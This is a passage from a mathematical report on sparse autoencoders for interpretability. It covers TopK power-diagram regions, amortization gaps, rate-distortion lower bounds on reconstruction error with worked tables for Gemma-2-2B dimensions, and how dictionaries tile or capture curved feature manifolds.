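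The theorem states that the regions of every TopK autoencoder form a k-th order power diagram. Conversely, for every such diagram there is a TopK encoder with exactly those regions. The proof of the first part is short. Let $\mu_i$ be the i-th row of the encoder matrix, let $b_i$ be the bias of latent i, and set $\alpha_i = 2b_i + \|\mu_i\|^2$. Then

$$P_i(x) = \|x\|^2 - 2\big(\langle \mu_i, x\rangle + b_i\big) .$$

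The term in brackets is the value of latent i before the TopK step, so the k largest latents are the ones whose centers have the smallest power distance.

So the encoder still divides the input space into cells, but each cell no longer corresponds to one stored vector. The earlier example of 100 atoms with k = 3 has up to 161,700 cells, which can't be arranged freely because 100 encoder rows and biases determine them all. In a smaller case with four latents and k = 2, there are six possible pairs, but along a straight line at most four of them can be the top two, whatever the encoder's weights. By contrast, six codewords can always divide the line into six cells.

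Capacity also remains finite. All reconstructions from one region lie in a single k-dimensional flat, which is the offset plus every weighted sum of that region's atoms. Because there are finitely many flats, data that fill more than k dimensions always have some reconstruction error, and the number of flats limits how small that error can be.

*SplInterp* also derives the most accurate autoencoder that is affine on each region. With the regions and their ranks fixed, this autoencoder reconstructs each vector as its region's mean plus a projection onto the leading principal components of that region's data. This amounts to clustering followed by local principal component analysis. If each extra component incurs a fixed penalty, the best rank for each region follows the local dimension of the data.

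A sparse autoencoder can't match this in general, because its regions all share one set of atoms. Giving each of 161,700 regions three directions of its own would take 485,100 directions, and the autoencoder has 100. Sharing also makes the coefficients interpretable, because a latent's value refers to the same atom in every region, whereas a local principal component has no connection to the components of other regions. In a test on 100 points in the plane, drawn from three clusters, TopK autoencoders consistently had lower error than k-means but higher error than k-means with one local component per cluster. The test illustrates this ordering, but it is far too small to show how much error sharing would add on neural activations.

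### From means to least squares

Lloyd's condition that each codeword is the mean of its cell has a direct counterpart. Put the data vectors, with the offset removed, in the columns of a matrix X, and put their codes in the columns of Z. With the codes fixed, finding the best atoms is a linear regression:

$$W = XZ^{\mathsf T}\,(ZZ^{\mathsf T})^{-1} .$$

In k-means, each code has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1. $ZZ^{\mathsf T}$ is then a diagonal matrix of cell counts, each column of $XZ^{\mathsf T}$ is the sum of the points in one cell, and the formula returns the cell means. With several active atoms per code, $ZZ^{\mathsf T}$ also has off-diagonal entries for pairs of atoms that are active together. The best position of an atom then depends on the atoms active with it, so it is usually not the mean of the vectors that use it.

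*SplInterp* turns this into a training method. It alternates gradient steps on the encoder with an exact least-squares solution for the decoder, much as Lloyd's procedure alternates between assignments and means. On handwritten digits, the method had substantially lower test error than ordinary gradient training, especially with little data. On activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B, it also did better with ReLU, but with TopK it was unstable at small k and did worse than ordinary training even at k = 320 and 640. An exact decoder step therefore doesn't guarantee a better autoencoder when the encoder step is only approximate.

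### The gap between the encoder and the best code

A quantizer's assignment is optimal, but a sparse autoencoder computes its code in one pass and may not find the best code for its dictionary. The resulting loss is called the amortization gap because a single trained encoder replaces a separate search for every input. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for each activation.

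The circle shows how the gap arises. With three atoms 120° apart, k = 2 and the offset at the center, the coefficient of atom 1 must fall to zero at atom 2 for points between atoms 1 and 2, and at atom 3 for points between atoms 1 and 3. These are two different linear functions of the input, but latent 1 has only one row of encoder weights. If the encoder's rows equal the atoms, the mean error is 0.17, whereas the best codes have zero error. Four atoms spaced 90° apart close the gap, because neighboring atoms are then perpendicular and their inner products with the input are exactly the right coefficients.

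Overlap between atoms causes the same trouble in larger dictionaries. Makhzani and Frey show that a TopK encoder carries out the first step of an iterative sparse coder, which would go on to solve for the coefficients by least squares and then revise its choice of atoms. They prove that this first step already finds the right atoms if

$$k\mu \le \frac{z_{\min}}{2 z_{\max}} ,$$

where μ is the largest absolute inner product between two atoms and $z_{\min}$ and $z_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest nonzero coefficients. The condition is demanding. By the Welch bound, which limits how little a set of unit vectors can overlap, 16,896 atoms in 768 dimensions have a μ of at least 0.035. Even if all the coefficients were equal, the guarantee would end at k = 14.

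O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that an encoder made of one linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity can't recover every sparse code, even under conditions that make exact recovery possible in principle. The result applies to m-dimensional data built from at most k of n sources, where k is at least 2 and n is greater than m. The encoder fails because its n values before the nonlinearity are a linear function of only m numbers, so they are confined to an m-dimensional subspace. This failure creates the amortisation gap, but the theorem doesn't give its size.

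On real activations, stronger encoding methods seem to reduce reconstruction error only modestly. O'Neill and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,896 atoms on 768-dimensional activations from GPT-2. A standard sparse autoencoder had a normalized error of 0.061 with 36 active atoms on average, and one with a hidden layer added to the encoder had an error of 0.055 with 31. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) kept the decoders of published autoencoders for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and replaced their encoders with a greedy search that used the same number of atoms. This reduced the unexplained variance by only 3 to 5%. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies dictionaries with few parameters, found that a trained encoder and a pursuit algorithm chose about 82% of the same atoms, and attributes the remaining difference in error to better coefficients.

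Replacing the encoder after training probably understates the encoder's effect, however, because training has already fitted the atoms to the codes that the original encoder produced. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, using synthetic data with known codes. An iterative solver recovered the codes almost perfectly with the true dictionary, but with an autoencoder's dictionary it did little better than the autoencoder's own encoder. Many of the learned atoms pointed in the wrong directions. The weak encoder can't be the only cause, since classical dictionary learning also failed once there were 5,000 latents. These experiments measured how well each method recovered the true codes, and a dictionary with the wrong atoms may still reconstruct well.

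Some newer encoders search more like a residual quantizer. The one in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses matching pursuit, which picks the atom that best matches the input, subtracts that atom's contribution, and repeats on the remainder. In *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), the error of such autoencoders kept falling when k was raised above its training value, while the error of TopK autoencoders rose sharply. Matching pursuit projects the remainder onto each new atom, so another atom can never increase the error. TopK takes every coefficient from the original input, so extra atoms can duplicate what the reconstruction already contains. A TopK autoencoder's error at one k is therefore a poor guide to its error with the same dictionary at a larger k.

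### Assumptions built into each encoder

A quantizer's codewords determine its best cells, but an autoencoder's activation rule restricts the shape of its regions before training begins. *Projecting Assumptions* derives what each rule assumes about the data. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from all others. This fails, for example, if two concepts share a direction and differ only in strength, because any half-space that contains the weaker one but not the origin also contains the stronger one. A quantizer could separate them with two codewords at different distances from the origin.

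TopK latents compete with one another, which allows more flexible regions. Without encoder biases, each latent's region is a union of pyramids with tips at the origin, which suits concepts that differ in angle. But TopK uses the same k for every input. If one concept varies along a line and another fills a five-dimensional subspace, k = 3 is more than the first needs and too few for the second. ReLU and JumpReLU can adapt the number of active latents to the input.

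In experiments ranging from toy data to real activations, *Projecting Assumptions* found that autoencoders missed concepts that didn't fit the assumptions built into them. SpaDE, an encoder designed to handle nonlinear boundaries and concepts of different dimensions, recovered some of the concepts the others missed. An error curve measured with one activation rule therefore may not hold for another, even with the same data, n and k.

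## How far a larger dictionary can lower error at fixed sparsity

Adding atoms to a dictionary gives its sums of k atoms more flats to lie on, which lowers the error at a rate that depends on the data. The closest analogue of Zador's theorem for such sums is a lower bound on the error for white Gaussian data, whose m components are independent and have equal variance σ². Unlike Zador's theorem, it is only an inequality, but it holds for every dictionary size n, not just in the limit of large n.

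### A lower bound for sparse sums

Fletcher, Rangan and colleagues (2006), in *Denoising by Sparse Approximation*, allow any dictionary of n atoms and, for each vector, the best possible choice of k atoms and coefficients. They prove that the error per dimension is still at least

$$\frac{D}{m} \;\ge\; \sigma^2 \left(1-\frac{k}{m}\right)\left(\frac{k}{m}\right)^{\frac{k}{m-k}} \binom{n}{k}^{-\frac{2}{m-k}} .$$

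The factor 1 − k/m is the error from using the same k atoms for every vector, since any k directions contain k/m of the variance. The last factor is the most that a choice among sets of atoms can gain. The middle factor comes from the method of proof and is close to 1 when k is far below m. If n is much larger than k, the number of sets is roughly $n^k/k!$, and the bound falls as

$$n^{-2k/(m-k)} .$$

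For k = 1 the exponent is 2/(m − 1), the same as for rays in the previous section.

The formula depends on the dictionary only through its size. It allows negative coefficients and assumes that the search always finds the best ones. A TopK autoencoder has neither advantage, so it can't achieve a lower error on such data.

The paper also prints a stronger bound for zero-mean data, but the formula can't be right. With two atoms in 100 dimensions and k = 1, it gives a minimum error of about 16 times the variance, even though reconstructing every point as zero gives an error equal to the variance. The appendix supports a much smaller improvement to the bound, which would raise the figures in the next table by 1 to 2%.

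### Where the bound comes from

The proof turns a sparse code into a message and compares the message with Shannon's limit. A sender finds the best sparse approximation of a vector and first reports which k atoms it uses. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ possible sets, so this takes at most $\log_2\binom{n}{k}$ bits. The receiver then knows which k-dimensional subspace contains the approximation. The sender uses another b bits to send rounded coordinates within that subspace. If the sender rounds long blocks of vectors jointly, the squared error from rounding is at most $m\sigma^2\, 2^{-2b/k}$ per vector.

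This rounding error lies inside the chosen subspace, and the error of the sparse approximation is perpendicular to it. The two squared errors therefore add up to the error of the whole message, which can't be below Shannon's limit for that number of bits. Subtracting the rounding error leaves

$$D \;\ge\; m\sigma^2\left( 2^{-2\left(\log_2\binom{n}{k} + b\right)/m} - 2^{-2b/k} \right).$$

The theorem follows from choosing the best b, the bit budget for the coordinates. If b is too small, the second term is large and the inequality is useless, while if b is too large, Shannon's limit becomes very low. At the best b, the error per dimension is the same inside the subspace as outside it, as in reverse water-filling when every component receives bits.

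A second theorem replaces $\log_2\binom{n}{k}$ with the entropy of the choice, H, which is the average number of bits needed to name the set of atoms when common sets have shorter labels. H is smaller than $\log_2\binom{n}{k}$ unless all sets are equally common, and a smaller H raises the lower bound on the error. At k = 50, a dictionary of 1,048,576 atoms with an H of only 486 bits has the same bound as a dictionary of 16,384 atoms in which all sets are equally common. H is hard to measure directly, but it can't exceed the sum of the on-off entropies of the individual latents, which are easy to compute from how often each latent is active.

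### An example with 2,304 dimensions

Activation vectors in the language model Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 components. The table evaluates the bound for white noise of that dimension with k = 50. The bits for coefficients are the values of b that give the strongest bound, about three bits per coefficient.

| Atoms n | Bits to choose 50 atoms | Bits for coefficients | Share of variance left, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
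| 16,384 | 486 | 152 | 66.7% |
| 1,048,576 | 786 | 159 | 55.4% |
| 16,777,216 | 986 | 163 | 49.0% |

The exponent is 100/2,254, or about 0.044. The number of atoms grows by a factor of 1,024 from the first row to the last, but the minimum error falls by only about a quarter. Halving the minimum error would take about 6 million times as many atoms.

Error still falls much faster with dictionary size for sums of codewords than for single codewords. A quantizer in 2,304 dimensions has an exponent of 2/2,304, about 51 times smaller than the sparse code's 0.044. By the rule s = 2/d, a quantizer would have an exponent of 0.044 on 45-dimensional data. But for the sparse code, 45 is just (m − k)/k and not the dimension of anything in the data, so the rule can't be used to infer a dimension from a sparse code's slope.

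The gain is so small because a larger dictionary adds few bits per dimension. Going from 16,384 to 1,048,576 atoms doubles the dictionary six times, so the label of each active atom grows by six bits, and 50 labels grow by 300 bits in total. Spread over 2,304 dimensions, that is 0.13 bits per dimension, which under Shannon's limit reduces the error by about 17%. Raising k to 77 while keeping 16,384 atoms gives a bound of 55.5%, almost the same as for 1,048,576 atoms and k = 50.

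The cost in bits is easy to overlook because k is the usual measure of how complex a sparse code is. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, also treat an autoencoder as a sender, but they measure its rate by the average number of active latents. On that measure, a larger dictionary costs nothing extra at fixed k. In bits, each doubling of n costs k more. (Later sections use such counts to choose n.)

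For unstructured data, the theorem therefore predicts a width exponent of at most about 2k/(m − k). But it bounds the error, not its slope, so a curve that starts well above the bound can fall faster for a while. This can happen if the smaller autoencoders in a series were badly trained, for example. A steeper exponent is good evidence of structure only if it persists over a wide range of n, or if the error falls below the bound.

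### How close a dictionary can come

Fletcher and colleagues tested how close dictionaries come to their lower bound in 4, 6 and 10 dimensions with one or two active atoms, searching every set of atoms for the best approximation. They used random dictionaries and Grassmannian ones, in which the smallest angle between the lines spanned by any two atoms is as large as possible. The simulated errors stayed above the bound and fell at about the predicted rate. The random dictionaries did almost as well as the Grassmannian ones. Another test, with random atoms and k = 1, went up to 100 dimensions, which is still far fewer than in a language model.

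Jeong and Kim (2009), in *Sparse Linear Representation*, prove that the bound is tight in one limit, where k stays constant and n grows exponentially with m. Their construction starts from a dictionary that covers the sphere evenly. In the limit, for every vector, some multiple of a single atom leaves at most a fraction $n^{-2/m}$ of the squared length. The same dictionary then approximates the remainder, and after k rounds the fraction is

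$$\left(n^{-2/m}\right)^k = n^{-2k/m},$$

which matches the lower bound because k is negligible compared with m. The procedure is essentially matching pursuit. In this regime, therefore, a greedy search is as good as an exhaustive one, and the guarantee covers the worst vector as well as the average.

Jeong and Kim caution that the dictionary must be exponentially large and that single atoms must already represent all vectors uniformly well. Real dictionaries are far from meeting these conditions. For one atom to remove half the squared length of any vector in 2,304 dimensions, a dictionary would need about $2^{1152}$ atoms. With 16 million atoms, the formula gives a reduction of 1.4% per selected atom. For small dictionaries, the formula can give impossible results. With 16,384 atoms and k = 50, it gives an error of 65.6%, below the lower bound of 66.7%.

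A different limit is closer to practice. Nakanishi-Ohno, Obuchi and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse approximation based on a random overcomplete basis*, let m grow while keeping the ratios n/m and k/m fixed, and draw the atoms at random. With the best choice of atoms for each vector, they find that for large n/m the error falls as

$$\left(\frac{n}{m}\right)^{-\frac{2r}{1-r}}, \qquad r = \frac{k}{m} .$$

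Since 2r/(1 − r) equals 2k/(m − k), this exponent matches the one in the lower bound. The derivation uses the replica method from statistical physics, which is not rigorous, but simulations with n = 2m and up to 50 dimensions agreed with the underlying theory. So if the data are white noise and the search is perfect, achieving this exponent requires neither an exponentially large dictionary nor training.

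The method of choosing atoms for each input matters more here than which atoms the dictionary contains. When Nakanishi-Ohno and colleagues chose atoms with an L1 penalty instead, the error fell only as 1/ln(n/m) rather than as a power of n, and only if they recomputed the coefficients by least squares afterwards. If they kept the shrunken coefficients, the error approached $(1-r)^2$ of the variance as n grew. For k = 50 and m = 2,304 that is 95.7%, compared with 97.8% for 50 atoms chosen at random. An L1 code can thus have an error floor that comes entirely from the penalty. This may partly explain why TopK's advantage over the ReLU baseline widened with n in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, although they trained their dictionaries and their data were not white noise. Orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy search that refits all coefficients after each step, did much better than L1 in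 the simulations but did not match the best possible choice.

### Sparse regression codes

Information theorists have also built compression codes from sparse sums. A sparse regression code is an additive quantizer whose L codebooks are sections of a random Gaussian matrix, each with M columns. The code fixes the coefficients in advance, so all $L\log_2 M$ bits identify which column it uses from each section.

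Venkataramanan, Sarkar and Tatikonda (2012), in *Lossy Compression via Sparse Linear Regression*, give a greedy encoder for it. Like a residual quantizer, it goes through the sections in turn, here picking the column with the largest inner product with the remainder and subtracting a fixed multiple of it. The inner products of the M columns with the remainder (scaled to unit length) are independent standard normal numbers, and the largest of them is about $\sqrt{2\ln M}$ when M is large. Each step therefore removes a fraction of about $2\ln M/m$ of the remaining squared error. After L steps, the remaining share is about

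$$\left(1-\frac{2\ln M}{m}\right)^{L} \approx e^{-2L\ln M/m} ,$$

which is Shannon's limit for $L\log_2 M$ bits. The total number of columns can be a low-order polynomial in m, whereas Shannon's random codebook needs exponentially many. A companion paper with the same main title, *Lossy Compression via Sparse Linear Regression* (2012), shows that with an ideal encoder these codes reach the limit for errors below a certain level, and *The Rate-Distortion Function and Excess-Distortion Exponent of Sparse Regression Codes* (2014) extends the result to all errors below the variance.

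The greedy encoder approaches Shannon's limit slowly. M must be on the order of $e^{1/\delta}$ to bring the excess error down to δ. In simulations at 0.79, 1.80 and 2.96 bits per number, Venkataramanan and colleagues measured errors of 0.397, 0.123 and 0.033 of the variance, which are 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 times the limit. This result also doesn't hold sparsity fixed, because the number of active columns grows almost in proportion to m.

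The same greedy method can, however, show how far above the lower bound the best dictionary's error could be at fixed k. The method divides 16,384 random atoms into 50 sections of about 328 and picks one atom from each, now with free coefficients. The largest of 328 standard normal numbers averages about 2.9, not the 3.4 that the approximation gives. Using 2.9, the error on 2,304-dimensional white noise is about 83% of the variance. With 1,048,576 atoms, it is about 70%. The lower bounds for these sizes were 67% and 55%, so the best dictionary's error lies between the bound and the greedy error at each size. From the smaller dictionary to the larger, the greedy error falls by 16% and the bound by 17%, which supports the small exponent even though the exact error at these sizes is unknown.

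### What structure does to the bound

Activation vectors are not white noise, which is the worst case for a given variance. In the simplest structured case, all the variance is spread evenly over r of the m dimensions. Projecting the atoms onto that subspace can only reduce the error, so the theorem applies with r in place of m. The exponent becomes 2k/(r − k), which grows quickly as r approaches k. The next table shows this for k = 50.

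| Dimensions r that contain the variance | Exponent of the bound | Factor in n that halves the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2,304 | 0.044 | about 6 million |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 724 |
| 500 | 0.22 | 23 |
| 200 | 0.67 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 2 | 1.4 |

At r = 50 the error can be zero. An exponent well above 0.044 is therefore possible without any sparse features, if the variance is concentrated enough. (How the exponents fitted to language models compare is a matter for a later section.)

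An error below the white-noise bound proves that the data are not white noise, but even principal component analysis can get below the bound. Suppose the variances along the 2,304 principal directions are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The first 50 directions then hold 54% of the variance, so a dictionary of just those directions leaves an error of 46%, compared with the white-noise bound of 67% for 16,384 atoms.

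A fairer comparison is with Gaussian data that have the same covariance as the activations. The proof still works if the reverse water-filling error, $D_G(R)$ for R bits, replaces the white-noise limit. With total variance V, this gives

$$D \;\ge\; \max_{b}\left[\, D_G\!\left(\log_2\tbinom{n}{k}+b\right) - V\,2^{-2b/k} \right].$$

The extension is this report's own calculation, not a published theorem. If an autoencoder's error falls below this value, its data have structure that the covariance doesn't capture. Sparse features or curved manifolds would produce such structure.

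Structure in the data lowers error only if the atoms fit it. When atoms are drawn uniformly from all directions, rotating a vector doesn't change its expected error, so under an optimal search the expected relative error is the same for every vector, structured or not. Sparse regression codes behave similarly. Venkataramanan and colleagues prove that their encoder achieves about the Gaussian error on any ergodic source (one whose long-run averages settle down) of the same variance, and they cite a proof by Amos Lapidoth that a random Gaussian codebook can't do better on any such source.

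Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared trained and random atoms on real activations. They trained JumpReLU autoencoders with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B at an average sparsity of 160. In one variant, the atoms stayed at their random starting directions while the encoder learned. In another, each atom could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, so up to 36% of its squared length could lie in other directions. The table compares their results with values calculated for white noise with the same m, n and k.

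| Data and dictionary | Share of variance left |
|---|---|
| White noise, any dictionary | at least 26% |
| White noise, random atoms, greedy search by sections | about 53% |
| Activations, frozen random atoms | 42% |
| Activations, atoms kept near random directions | 21% |
| Activations, fully trained atoms | 15% |

The trained autoencoder's error is clearly below the white-noise bound, while the error with frozen atoms is not. Small adjustments to random directions were enough to cross the bound. The comparison is approximate because, with JumpReLU, 160 is only the average number of active atoms. It also can't distinguish the effect of sparse features from that of unequal variances. The frozen atoms may have had some structure too, since Korznikov and colleagues describe two ways of drawing them, one uniform and one that follows the covariance of the activations.

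An error above the bound, however, doesn't show that structure is absent. Korznikov and colleagues also built 100-dimensional data from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active in each vector, and trained autoencoders with 3,200 latents and a sparsity of 20. When all the directions were equally common, three of the four types of autoencoder left about 33% of the variance unexplained. That is about 12 times the bound for these sizes, since the minimum error for white noise is 2.7%. A dictionary of the true directions with a good search would have had almost no error. The bound is most useful when k is a small fraction of m, because it is then high enough for a trained autoencoder's error to fall below it.

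Finally, data can combine structure with white noise. The theorem holds for Gaussian data with any mean, so it applies to each fixed structured vector with noise added. The total error, averaged over the structured vectors, is therefore at least the bound for the noise alone. With m = 2,304 and k = 50, at least 67% of the noise variance remains with 16,384 atoms and at least 55% with 1,048,576, however well the dictionary captures the structure. This remainder shrinks so slowly as the dictionary grows that it can look like an error floor, as it can for a quantizer on noisy data.

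## What sparse dictionaries do on curved manifolds

On white noise, the error falls slowly as the dictionary grows. It can fall much faster on a feature manifold, because the data are confined to a thin, curved set. The rate depends on the manifold's shape and on how the reconstruction is divided among the atoms.

Besides the intrinsic dimension d, the embedding dimension r matters here, which is the dimension of the smallest affine subspace that contains the manifold. A circle has d = 1 and r = 2, a helix has d = 1 and r = 3, and the surface of a ball has d = 2 and r = 3. In the three laws below, n and k count only the atoms that represent one manifold. An activation vector with several active features needs the sum of these counts over all of those features.

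### Three error laws

In tiling, one atom is active per point (k = 1). The atoms work like codewords, so the squared error falls as $n^{-2/d}$. Canas, Poggio and Rosasco (2012), in *Learning Manifolds with K-Means and K-Flats*, prove that the optimal k-means error falls at least this fast on a smooth, bounded manifold, even in a space of infinitely many dimensions. Tiling can therefore reach this rate whatever the embedding dimension.

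Flat patches approximate the surface more closely than single points because they account for the spread along it, so the only remaining error comes from the surface curving away from the patch. For a patch of width h on a surface of curvature κ, the distance between them is proportional to κh², and the squared error to κ²h⁴. Since h shrinks as $n^{-1/d}$, the squared error falls as $n^{-4/d}$. For example, if a curve is cut into arcs of length h, the best single point for each arc leaves a squared error of h²/12, while the best straight line leaves κ²h⁴/720.

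Canas and colleagues prove a bound of this form for k-flats, a version of k-means that fits k d-dimensional flats instead of k points. The constant depends on the curvature averaged over the manifold, so one small, sharp bend has little effect on it. With N training samples and a well-chosen number of flats, the bound on held-out error falls as $N^{-2/(d+4)}$, faster than the $N^{-1/(d+2)}$ for k-means.

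A dictionary can imitate k-flats with d + 1 active atoms. It needs the extra atom because d atoms span only a flat through the offset, and a patch usually lies elsewhere. Each patch uses a fixed number of atoms, so the number of patches grows in proportion to n and the exponent stays 4/d. *Multiscale Geometric Methods for Data Sets II* (2011) notes that smoothness beyond continuous curvature does not improve the rate for flat patches, and that a better rate requires higher-order pieces. Curvature affects the constant, while dimension affects the rate, which fits what Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) found on 150 synthetic manifolds in *The Geometric Wall*.

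The last option is a fixed group of atoms that spans the whole r-dimensional flat. If coefficients can have either sign, r atoms reproduce every point exactly. If coefficients must be non-negative and the offset is at the manifold's center, r + 1 atoms are enough, as three were for the circle. With 2r atoms, one opposite pair per axis, a plain ReLU encoder also finds the exact coefficients, because each pair splits a coordinate into its positive and negative parts. The error is then zero, so adding more atoms cannot reduce it.

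| Arrangement | Active atoms needed | Embedding dimension r | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiling | 1 | any | falls as $n^{-2/d}$ |
| Flat patches | d + 1 | any, but the error can be zero if r = d + 1 | falls as $n^{-4/d}$ |
| Fixed group | r | at most k | zero once n reaches r + 1 to 2r |

### A curve in four dimensions

A manifold's embedding dimension can be much larger than its intrinsic dimension. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) studied neurons in the image model InceptionV1 that detect curves of different orientations, and found that they are all readouts of a single closed loop. As the orientation makes one full turn, different components of the loop go around once, twice and three times. These three harmonics account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. Each harmonic occupies a plane, so it takes six dimensions to capture 89% of the variance of this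 one-dimensional concept.

A simpler loop has two harmonics of equal strength:

$$x(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta,\ \cos2\theta,\ \sin2\theta) .$$

It has d = 1 and r = 4. The table gives its mean squared error when the loop is cut into equal arcs and each arc has its own best k atoms. (The calculation is not from any of the papers.)

| Active atoms k | Error with 8 arcs | Error with 16 arcs | Limiting power law |
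|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.117 | 0.031 | (arcs)⁻² |
| 2 | 0.0012 | 0.000075 | (arcs)⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 0.0000085 | 0.00000013 | (arcs)⁻⁶ |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | none |

Sixteen atoms leave an error of 0.031 when used as 16 tiles, but only 0.0012 when used as eight pairs. With k = 4, five atoms in total reduce the error to zero. The row for k = 3 goes beyond flat patches because the third atom lets each arc's flat follow the bend as well. Following the bend takes more atoms on surfaces of higher dimension, since a d-dimensional surface can bend into as many as d(d+1)/2 further directions.

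So a measured width exponent does not determine the dimension of a manifold, because tiling with d = 2 and flat patches with d = 4 both give an exponent of 1.

### Sums of manifolds

Additive codes have another advantage over quantizers when several manifolds are active at once. Suppose each vector is the sum of two independent points, one on each of two unit circles in perpendicular planes. The sums form a two-dimensional torus, so by Zador's theorem the error of a quantizer with $n$ codewords falls only as $n^{-1}$, and is about 0.10 for $n = 64$. A dictionary of the same size can use 32 atoms for each circle and approximate each vector by adding one atom from each set. Its error is 0.0064 and falls as $n^{-2}$.

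*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* proves a related result about methods that reconstruct vectors as weighted averages of stored points. If the stored points closely cover the sum of two manifolds in perpendicular subspaces, the points must lie away from each individual manifold, unless the other manifold passes near zero. Such a method therefore describes combinations of concepts and can't isolate one of them.

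This affects the most direct use of flat patches on language models. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) divided the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B into as many as 32,000 regions, each with a center and 10 local directions. The regions were often easy to interpret. But the method assumes that each activation comes from one region, and its reconstruction averages over regions instead of adding them. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* tested the method on Llama, where it explained about 55% of the variance, while most sparse autoencoders explained around 85%. Fel and colleagues found the same weakness on synthetic sums of manifolds, where adding the regions' contributions raised the recovered share of each manifold's variance from 0.38 to 0.88.

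### Autoencoders trained on one manifold

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) tested which arrangement training produces by training ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty on points from a single manifold. On a circle, the latents tiled the curve, each firing on one arc. The arcs shrank as latents were added, and the loss could keep falling until there were dozens of latents.

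Hollow spheres of higher dimension absorbed far more latents, some at least 10,000 without a plateau. In dimensions 6 to 8, the loss between 100 and 10,000 latents fell with a slope of only about 0.05 on a log-log plot. Tiling predicts a slope of 2/d, which is 0.25 to 0.33 for d from 6 to 8.

The likely reason is that the measured loss includes the L1 penalty. For a point at distance 1 from the offset, the coefficients of unit-length atoms must add up to at least the length s of the reconstruction, and the reconstruction misses the point by at least 1 − s. The loss is therefore at least

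$$(1-s)^2 + \lambda s \;\ge\; \lambda - \frac{\lambda^2}{4} ,$$

which is 0.0975 at the λ = 0.1 used in these experiments. No number of latents can get below this value. Moving the offset doesn't help either, because the average distance to the points of a sphere is smallest from its center.

The loss also starts close to this limit. For spheres in 6 to 8 dimensions, a dictionary with one opposite pair of atoms per axis has only 12 to 16 latents, and its best loss is 0.19 to 0.21. Larger dictionaries can reduce that by at most a factor of about 2.2, so the average slope over the hundredfold range in the experiment must be below 0.2, however well the atoms tile the sphere. This explanation is an inference from the loss function, and Michaud and colleagues do not offer it. If it is right, 0.05 is a poor estimate of the width exponent for reconstruction error.

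Without a penalty, four latents can reconstruct a circle exactly. With λ = 0.1, their best loss is about 0.122, and unlimited tiling would reduce it to 0.0975 by representing each point with one coefficient instead of two. The autoencoder tiles because doing so lowers the penalty, not because it lacks directions. Tiling would not lower the loss of a TopK autoencoder with enough active latents.

The result changes when the radius varies. For points at distances between 0.5 and 2 from the center, Michaud and colleagues found that the loss stopped improving at about twice the embedding dimension. The latents had probably formed opposite pairs along a set of axes, which is the fixed-group solution. JumpReLU autoencoders behaved the same way on both kinds of data. Because real features vary in strength, Michaud and colleagues consider this plateau probably the strongest argument against the worry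 that manifolds absorb most of a large dictionary's latents at the expense of rarer features.

The encoder's shape may explain this, though this is again an inference. On a hollow sphere, the flat boundary of a ReLU latent can cut off a small cap. When the radius varies, no single boundary selects the same narrow range of directions at every radius. For example, if the boundary is at distance 0.9 from the center, points at radius 1 activate the latent within 26° of its direction, points at radius 2 activate it within 63°, and points at radius 0.5 never activate it. Without biases, TopK selects latents by direction alone, so TopK autoencoders might still tile data of varying radius, but the experiments did not include them.

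### Capture, shattering and dilution

Real activation vectors contain many manifolds at once. For this case, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* distinguishes three outcomes.

- In *capture*, a group of at most r atoms reconstructs every point of the manifold to within a chosen error, using the coefficients that the encoder produces.
- In *shattering*, different atoms handle different regions and rarely fire together.
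- In *dilution*, several atoms fire at each point and neighboring points share many of them, but no group of at most r atoms accounts for the whole manifold.

Capture corresponds to the fixed group and shattering to tiling. Dilution resembles overlapping flat patches with more atoms than the geometry requires.

The paper also gives a theorem on when capture is possible. Suppose that some r atoms span the manifold's flat, that the largest absolute inner product μ between any two atoms in the dictionary satisfies

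$$\mu < \frac{1}{2r-1} ,$$

and that the autoencoder reconstructs every point of the manifold with an error of at most ε. Then an idealized sparse coder with the same dictionary captures the manifold with an error proportional to ε. The proof compares the autoencoder's code with the exact code on the r atoms. Both give nearly the same vector, so their difference is a combination of atoms that almost cancels. When atoms overlap so little, this is possible only if the atoms outside the group have very small coefficients.

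These conditions are hard to meet. For r = 3, a single pair of atoms with an inner product of 0.2 anywhere in the dictionary violates them. They also rule out tiling, because μ is at least 0.5 once three atoms lie in a circle's plane, and the limit for r = 2 is 1/3. The theorem also assumes that the right group exists, so it doesn't predict whether training will find one.

Another difficulty is that the proof allows negative coefficients, but a ReLU autoencoder has none. Two atoms with non-negative coefficients can explain at most 75% of the variance of a circle centered on the offset. The natural remedy is to use opposite pairs of atoms, but this gives μ = 1, which violates the condition. A group of 2r such atoms would reconstruct the manifold perfectly but would not count as capturing it.

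The same problem affects the paper's statistical test for the three outcomes. The test fits an Ising model, which estimates how strongly each pair of latents tends to fire together or apart after accounting for the other latents. Mostly positive couplings in a small group indicate capture, mostly negative ones in a large group indicate shattering, and a mixture in a large group indicates dilution. But opposite atoms never fire together, so even a perfect set of pairs would have some strongly negative couplings.

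### A benchmark with known manifolds

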